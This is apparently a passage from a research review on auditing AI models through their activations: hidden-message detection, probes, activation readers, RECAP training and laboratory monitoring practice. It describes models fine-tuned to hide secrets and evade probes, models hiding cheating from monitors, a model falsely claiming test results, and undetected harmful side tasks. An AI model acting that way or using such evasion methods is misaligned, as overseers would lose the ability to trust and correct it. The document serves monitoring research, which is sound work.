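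Neither paraphraser did much against the last two codes, which carry the message in the meaning of the text. A paraphraser that preserves the meaning also preserves the code. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found the same weakness with messages carried by the pattern of steps in a model's reasoning. In four model families, these messages survived a strong paraphraser better than keyword codes did. A paraphraser designed to counter this strategy blocked much of the hidden communication, but its designer had to know about the strategy beforehand.

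All six loan codes were detectable from the steganographic gap, with a sentinel trained on ordinary summaries scoring 27 to 52 percentage points below the receiver. Part of the largest gap was due to the coded summaries' unfamiliar style rather than a hidden message. When the sentinel rewrote those summaries in its own style before assessing them, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%.

Paraphrase tests on NLAs avoid one problem with Anthropic's method, because the same reconstructor reads both the original and the paraphrase, and no model has to learn a code from examples. They still cannot distinguish a code from content that the paraphraser damaged.

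### Probes for a secret in the prompt

An overseer who has the suspect model's weights can also use its activations to detect a message hidden in its text. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, studied models fine-tuned to pass on a secret from the prompt through innocent-looking text. They calculated that a model can hide a lot of information this way while its outputs shift no more than they would under ordinary fine-tuning, so they looked for the secret in the activations instead.

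The researchers put a different secret into each of 1,000 prompts and recorded activations from four layers as the fine-tuned model wrote its answer. One set of probes predicted each hidden bit, which requires knowing the code. Another probe predicted a numerical representation of the secret, which requires only suspecting that the model is passing it on. Because the original model had also read the secrets, the researchers ran the same tests on it to see whether fine-tuning made the secrets easier to recover.

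Probes recovered secrets with up to 33% higher accuracy from the later layers of the fine-tuned models. For most codes, the bit probes reached 95% to 100% at the last layer, against about 60% for the original models. The result held when a quarter of the training data was ordinary instructions. In a control, the researchers scrambled the message so that nobody could decode it from the text. The probe for the secret itself still did better on three of the four fine-tuned models in each of the control's two versions, while the bit probes distinguished only three of the eight cases. A probe can therefore detect that a model is using a secret even when the text doesn't reveal it.

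In a follow-up, *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) measured how much the probe's score varies on the original model and set an alarm threshold that this model's score would exceed 5% of the time. They flagged a fine-tuned model only if its score exceeded the threshold at every layer they tracked. A linear probe and a small neural network each missed one of five models, but together they caught all five.

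An auditor cannot tell from the 5% figure how often an innocent fine-tuned model would be flagged, because the threshold comes from the original model. That rate matters because hidden messages are probably rare. Suppose one in 1,000 fine-tuned models hides messages, and a test catches 90% of those and flags 5% of innocent ones. The test would raise about 55 false alarms for every real case it caught. *STEGOGUARD-LM* makes the same general point about text detectors.

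### Recovering a signal with narrow prompts

The follow-up also showed that models can be trained to evade such probes while still passing on secrets. But Westphal and colleagues then found a way to make the secrets detectable again. They argue that an evasive model has to mix the secret with incidental variation, such as how a prompt is phrased.

For example, let s be the secret bit and r a detail of the prompt's phrasing that is equally often 0 or 1. Suppose the activation stores 0 if s and r are equal and 1 if they differ. Someone who ignores r then learns nothing about s from the stored bit. But if the auditor uses only prompts with r = 0, the stored bit always equals s.

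More generally, the researchers prove that if the remaining freedom in phrasing holds fewer bits than the secret, a model that still passes on the secret cannot keep the relevant part of its activations identical to the original model's. To test this, they generated prompts from one sentence template and changed only the topic. The secret became easier to recover as these prompts made up a larger share of a 2,000-prompt test set. With enough of them, both kinds of probe could distinguish all five evasive models from the originals.

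The theorem guarantees that some difference exists, but not that a simple probe will find it. The experiment tested models that had learned to evade probes on varied prompts, so the method may not work as well against a model trained with narrow prompts in mind.

### From text to activation readers

Researchers have run three kinds of comparison on activation readers, but none involved a target that was trying to send a message.

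| Comparison | What it can catch | Typical false alarm | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers of different origin | A code or blind spot that only one reader has | One reader is weaker | A second reader of known skill |
| A reader and a probe | False or missing reports about a chosen concept | The reader makes an ordinary error | The concept and labelled examples |
| A model and an earlier checkpoint | Anything that changed in between | Fine-tuning had a harmless side effect | An earlier version the auditor trusts |

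### Two readers of different origin

This comparison exposed the blind spots described in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* and the private codes in the synthetic stories of *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. In those stories, explanations scored 0.17 to 0.38 lower with an independent reconstructor than with the one trained alongside the verbaliser. In runs without codes, the difference was about 0.003.

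Anwar and colleagues applied the steganographic gap only to text, but an auditor could also apply it to a reader's explanations. The receiver would be a copy of the target, and the sentinel would be an unrelated model of similar ability. Both would try to answer a question about the target's situation that the transcript does not settle, first without the explanations and then with them. If the explanations helped the copy more, that would suggest they mean something to it that they do not mean to other models.

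The auditor would first have to run the test on a comparison target that has no reason to signal. Suppose the copy gains 20 points more than the sentinel on the suspect target and 15 points more on the comparison target. The copy's general advantage would then explain 15 of the 20 points, leaving 5 unexplained.

Using the activation itself as the message would work less well. A copy of the target can use activations directly, whereas the overseer's reader always loses information, so the copy would nearly always get more from the activation than the reader does. Denamganaï found such a gap in ordinary models, using a hint test with a probe in place of the receiver.

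### A reader and a probe

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* used probes to check an NLA's claims about synthetic stories. The monitor flagged a claim only if a probe confidently contradicted it. Every flagged claim was false, but the monitor caught only 27 of the 733 false claims. Most of the facts were too hard to read from the activation for a probe to be confident.

With a small model trained on real text, a probe ranked the NLA's true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.82. The same probe's AUC fell to 0.51, about chance, on explanations altered to include false claims that kept the reconstruction score high. These claims were harder to distinguish from the truth. An auditor should therefore test a probe on false claims that are close to the truth as well as on random ones.

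A probe can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. The probes in the blind-spot study may have identified the fine-tuned model instead of its secret word. Testing a probe on models absent from its training data would rule this out.

The method from *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* could extend to readers, although this remains a proposal. An auditor would put random facts into a target's prompts and test whether a probe recovers them more easily from the target than from the original model. If the probe did, and the reader never mentioned the facts, the auditor would have a specific omission to investigate. However, the facts might persist for a harmless reason, and the test would not detect hidden information that the auditor had not planted.

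### A model and its earlier checkpoint

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* also compared fine-tuned models with the original model. The researchers averaged each model's activations over the same set of prompts, subtracted the original model's average, and applied the logit lens to the difference. The secret word ranked high when cooperative models were giving hints. It ranked lower when models were refusing to answer or discussing something else, in some cases about as low as it would by chance.

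Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied the same idea to one activation at a time, using a difference reader trained on secret-word models. Either method can reveal what fine-tuning added, but averaging will miss a message that changes from prompt to prompt. For example, a signal would cancel out if it appeared in half the prompts and its opposite appeared in the other half.

A probe or reader built for an earlier checkpoint can also go out of date. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, probes fell nearly to chance within 1,500 steps of further training, although the activations still contained the information. The researchers recorded activations from both versions of the model on the same texts, then fitted a linear map with a constant shift from one set to the other. This needed no labels and fully restored the probes in all nine cases. An auditor who skipped this step could mistake ordinary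 drift for evasion.

The map could also hide evidence if the auditor fitted it on suspicious texts, because it might correct for the change the auditor wanted to find. Fitting it on ordinary texts and then applying it to suspicious ones should avoid this. The auditor could also fine-tune a second model on harmless data for the same length of time to estimate how much difference training alone makes.

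## What makes hidden states harder to misreport?

A developer can train the target to keep chosen facts easy to read, use readers that have less in common with the target, or keep some readers out of the target's training. Training the target has the best experimental support. In small models, it removed private codes from explanations of synthetic stories and let a probe catch false statements about the chosen facts in real text. The experiments did not include a target trained to resist.

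### Training the target to stay readable

NLA training never changes the target. If a fact is faint or scattered in the target's activations, a better verbaliser can do little about it. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto therefore trains the target as well. The method, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), attaches small linear classifiers called heads to one of the target's layers. While the target learns to predict text, the heads learn to predict chosen facts from its activations, and training lowers the sum

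L = L_LM + w · L_head

L_LM is the target's error at predicting the next token, L_head is the heads' error, and w sets how much the heads' error counts. Training adjusts the target's weights to reduce both errors, so the target learns to store the chosen facts where a linear classifier can find them. The correct answers come from the text, not from the target's self-reports.

A head trained alongside the target could learn an encoding that works only between the two. To rule this out, Dingeto measures success only with probes trained after the target has finished training.

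In the synthetic stories where ordinary NLAs had developed private codes, fresh probes could read the chosen facts perfectly in all five RECAP runs. New NLAs trained on these targets stated the facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. For the story about Mia, the explanation now put her in the forest with a compass. It still gave a wrong ending, which the activation could not contain, but the reconstruction did not depend on that word. In a smaller test with one random seed, choosing just one of the three available facts also prevented codes, though it is unclear why.

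Prediction error rose by 0.001 nats per token, which means that the model gave the correct next token about 0.1% less probability on average.

### Results on real text

Dingeto also continued training Pythia-160M with RECAP. Here the heads learned to detect which of 64 common content words had appeared in the recent text.

The main measure is the AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random case where a word is present than to a random case where it is absent. Fresh probes reached 0.97 to 0.99 with RECAP, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 on an ordinary version of the model. RECAP raised the model's loss by about 0.010 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.015 to 0.034, so the true increase could be zero. With 512 words, the increase was between 0.14 and 0.20 nats, which means 13% to 18% less probability for the correct token.

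The explanations improved less than the probes. Of the context words that a new verbaliser stated, 44% were correct, up from 6%. False words that the reconstruction depended on became less common but did not disappear. The share of grounded words still exceeded the share of true words by 33 percentage points, down from 42.

A probe set to find as many words as the verbaliser did was right about 80% of the time. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth made the verbaliser that accurate. So on real text, an auditor who wants to check one of the chosen facts should use a probe and treat the verbaliser's explanation as a source of claims to check.

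### Can a probe catch an edited explanation?

Someone who adds a lie to an explanation can choose the lie that lowers the reconstruction score least. Dingeto tested this by replacing a true word in Pythia explanations with one of the 64 words that was absent from the text. A random false word lowered the score by 0.173. The least damaging one lowered it by only 0.022, or 87% less, so the score was nearly useless for catching the lie.

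The probes read the activation, which the edit had not changed. The table shows how well they ranked true words above false ones.

| How the attacker chose the false word | AUC with RECAP | AUC without RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Closest to the true word in the model's representation | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Highest reconstruction score | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Most likely to fool the probe, at little cost in score | 0.91 | 0.24 |

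The attacker in the last row knows the probe. An AUC below 0.5 means that the probe usually scores the lie above the truth. Both probes read an unaltered activation, but only the RECAP probe stayed reliable. An independent view of the activation is therefore not enough if the fact is hard to read from it.

This test covers a dishonest or altered report but not evasion or misdirection by the target, because nobody shaped the activations to mislead the probe. A target trained to resist might store a false value where the probe looks for the true one.

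### What RECAP does not cover

The protection applies only to the chosen facts. For the next 64 most common words, which the heads had not learned, RECAP gave no advantage, with an AUC of 0.66 compared with 0.70 for the ordinary model. A developer would need to know in advance what a target might hide and have correct answers to train the heads on. When the facts are about which words a text contains, the answers can be read from the text. To cover plans to mislead a user, the developer would have to create examples, and the target might represent a real plan differently.

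RECAP also shows what an activation stores, which may differ from what the target uses. When Dingeto altered the activation at the layer with the heads, the target's behaviour hardly changed. A target could in principle store a fact accurately where the probe reads it and compute its plans elsewhere.

The effect also fades if training continues without the heads. The fresh probes' AUC fell from about 0.99 to 0.84 after 250 such steps, and to about 0.80, close to the ordinary model's, after 2,000. Using the heads at every tenth step kept it between 0.85 and 0.90. Since developers usually train a model in several stages, they would have to keep the heads in all of them. RECAP cannot make a finished model readable without training it further. The largest model tested has 160 million parameters, far fewer than the models that laboratories audit.

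### Two simpler fixes that failed

One apparently easier fix is to train the target so that its activations move closer to the NLA's reconstructions. Dingeto found that this destroyed information at every strength tested. To see why, write an activation as h = a + b, where the explanation conveys a and leaves out b. A good reconstructor returns a, so the training error is

‖h − a‖² = ‖b‖²

The target can lower this error by shrinking b, the information the reader was missing. The explanation then looks complete because there is less to explain. Freshly trained probes also lost accuracy, so the information was gone rather than moved. The target's text predictions were as good as before, so a developer who checked only those would not have noticed the loss.

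The other fix keeps the target unchanged and rewards the verbaliser for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The audit of the released Qwen NLA found that the verbaliser earned this reward by rearranging its sentences. Selecting the best explanation afterwards also helped little. When a judge picked the most truthful of five, the share of false claims fell only from 75% to 69%, because nearly all the candidates had similar faults.

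### Why probes go stale

A linear probe measures how far an activation points in one fixed direction. Further training can change the direction in which the target represents a property. The old probe then measures the wrong direction, even though the activations still contain the information.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often probes go stale after a model update, using two open models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, or whether the model should refuse. Duan trained them on the original models and ran them unchanged on updated versions, counting a probe as stale if its AUC fell by at least 0.05.

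Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, made only 1% to 3% of probes stale. Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter made 43% stale, and fine-tuning a quantised model made 54% stale. Across all updates, probes for personal data went stale 57% of the time and probes for refusal 8%. A small fall in AUC can also accompany a larger practical loss in detection. For harmful requests, the median AUC fell by only 0.024, but the median probe's detection rate fell by ten percentage points at a threshold with 1% false alarms.

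Duan repaired all 111 stale cases tried, using the same kind of label-free map that restored outdated probes in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. In that study's small models, a rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering the rest required stretching or mixing 16 to 64 directions, so the representation had changed shape as well as orientation.

Oracles and verbalisers also expect activations in the old format, so a developer could place the same map in front of one, but neither study tried this.

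### Readers of independent origin

A reader built from an unrelated model cannot inherit the target's habits, and it has had no chance to develop a private code with the target's usual reader. It can't interpret the target's format on its own, but there is some evidence that a simple adapter can solve this. Dingeto took probes from one small model and applied them to models trained from different random starts. The probes failed completely until a linear map with a constant shift, fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations, restored them in all six pairings. These models shared a design and were trained on the same kind of stories, whereas models from different companies differ much more.

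A second reader adds most when its mistakes are unrelated to the first reader's. If each reader names a concept at 20% of positions and their misses are independent, at least one names it at 36% of positions. If they miss it at the same positions, the figure stays at 20%. Two readers from different families could still have been trained on summaries by the same language model, or on the same question datasets, and so miss the same things. In Denamganaï's hint test, switching from the NLA to an activation oracle or the logit lens did not help.

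Using a reader with an independent origin therefore protects well against private codes and inherited tendencies not to report, but much less against activations that are hard for any reader to describe.

### Answers that pass through a list of concepts

An ordinary oracle does not show which part of an activation led to its answer. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-part reader. An encoder turns the activation into a short list of active concepts, chosen from a large learned set, and a decoder answers questions using only that list.

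An auditor can then inspect the concepts behind an answer. If the decoder reports that the target is worried about legal consequences, the auditor can look up other texts that activate the same concepts, or remove a concept from the list and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same with an empty list, the decoder produced it from the question alone.

The list also leaves less room for a hidden message. If 10 of 10,000 concepts are active, there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose them, so the choice can carry at most log₂(2.7 × 10³³) ≈ 111 bits, compared with roughly 2,000 for an explanation in ordinary English. The strengths of the concepts would add more bits if the decoder received them.

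But the encoder and decoder learn together, much like a verbaliser and reconstructor, so the decoder could come to use a concept for something other than what its example texts suggest. An auditor checking examples will catch this only by looking at cases where the decoder relies on the concept, as well as those where the concept is strongest. A short list of concepts also omits more. In the Haiku 3.5 audit, the sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the hidden motive. *Predictive Concept Decoders* notes that sparse methods often learn concepts that never become active, which wastes part of the set. The bottleneck makes a reader's answer easier to check, but it does not stop a target from shaping which concepts appear.

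### Keeping some readers out of training

A reader can stop being a useful test if its reports affect the target's training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* cites work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning learned to hide their cheating instead of stopping. The defence is to reserve some readers for measurement and never use their reports to reward the target, filter its training data or choose between versions of it.

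A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that half of all training runs produce a model with a hidden aim, and that a reader catches 90% of these models without false alarms. A model that passes then has a hidden aim with probability

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 9%

Now suppose the developer rewards models for passing. None of the hidden aims go away, but the reader now misses 80% of them instead of 10%. A model that passes has a hidden aim with probability

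0.40 / (0.40 + 0.50) ≈ 44%

The reports look better than before and mean much less.

Discarding models that fail and starting again is a milder use of the reader. If the new runs are independent, the reader still misses only 10% of hidden aims, and the risk for a model that passes remains 9%. But this reader has missed every hidden aim that remains, so the developer needs a different reader to find them.

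A held-out test revealed a bad training signal in Dingeto's experiments. In the first version with 512 words, the heads' training error fell, but fresh probes could read the words no better than before. Most words are absent from most texts, and the heads had simply learned to predict "absent". Giving more weight to the rare cases where a word was present fixed the problem.

RECAP trains the target on what classifiers read without breaking the rule, because its training discourages hiding. Penalising reports of deception rewards a target whose deception looks like something else, but RECAP's heads have to give the correct answer whether or not it is welcome, so hiding the fact raises their error. This holds only while the labels are right and the developer does not also reward the target for particular answers.

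The main drawback of holding readers back is losing a useful training signal. If a reader detects deception during training, the most direct response would be to train the deception away, but the rule forbids using the reader for that. The developer can still look for the cause, as Anthropic did with the faulty translation data, but this is slower and may fail. Separate readers also cost more to build and need updating as the target changes. Holding a reader back does not fully protect it, since the *Neural Chameleons* model evaded monitors it had never trained against. A held-out reader that is nearly a copy of the training reader would be the most vulnerable to evasion.

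### The cost of reading

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every position of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million generated tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full readings impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. They also rule out using an NLA to read every token during a large model's reinforcement learning, though a probe might need little enough compute to do so.

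Auditors therefore read samples, and a sample can miss something brief. Suppose a plan is present at 20 of 5,000 positions. A random sample of 50 includes at least one of them 18% of the time. If the reader can name the plan at only one in five of those 20 positions, the chance that it reports the plan at all falls to about 4%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used samples of 50 to measure evaluation awareness, and think sampling is one reason they missed suspicions that Opus 4.6 had written down in the blackmail test.

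Running a probe on every token and the NLA only where the probe responds would use the budget better, but a target that evades the probe would also avoid the NLA. Using part of the budget to run the NLA at random positions limits this problem, since the target cannot predict which ones an auditor will read.

### What the laboratories do

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a Claude-based investigator that uses an NLA to review transcripts. It looks for places where the NLA's explanations differ from what the model wrote. Claude then groups the findings, and people review the groups.

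In one case, the model wrote that its new strategy for a game "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it had no way to run code. The NLA explanations at those words described an invented experiment. In another case, the explanations described a long emotional support conversation as a graded exercise, which nothing in the conversation had suggested. Anthropic found the overall pattern similar to that of earlier models and saw no sign of significant misalignment.

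The investigator mostly read transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, from an early version of the model. Its findings could therefore help explain suspicious behaviour, but they are weak evidence about behaviour that looked normal. The card's description of the method includes no test of whether the model could mislead the NLA, and no error rate for the findings. The investigator and the target are also both Claude models, and the card reports that Mythos 5.1 graded bad transcripts 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

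Anthropic tested the model against monitors that read text, and it sometimes completed a harmful side task without being detected. It was also among the best models tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. These tests did not directly evaluate monitors that read activations. The card also cites the company's August 2026 risk report, which raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The stated reason was incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not anything found by reading activations.

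OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes probes, which read activations, as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. The later layers are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, before people respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and treats how to monitor agents without encouraging them to evade detection as a separate problem.

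Both companies may come to depend more on activations. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied models at OpenAI and expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. Better base models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. They name activations as one alternative. Duan's results imply that a laboratory relying on probes would need to recheck them after every round of fine-tuning.
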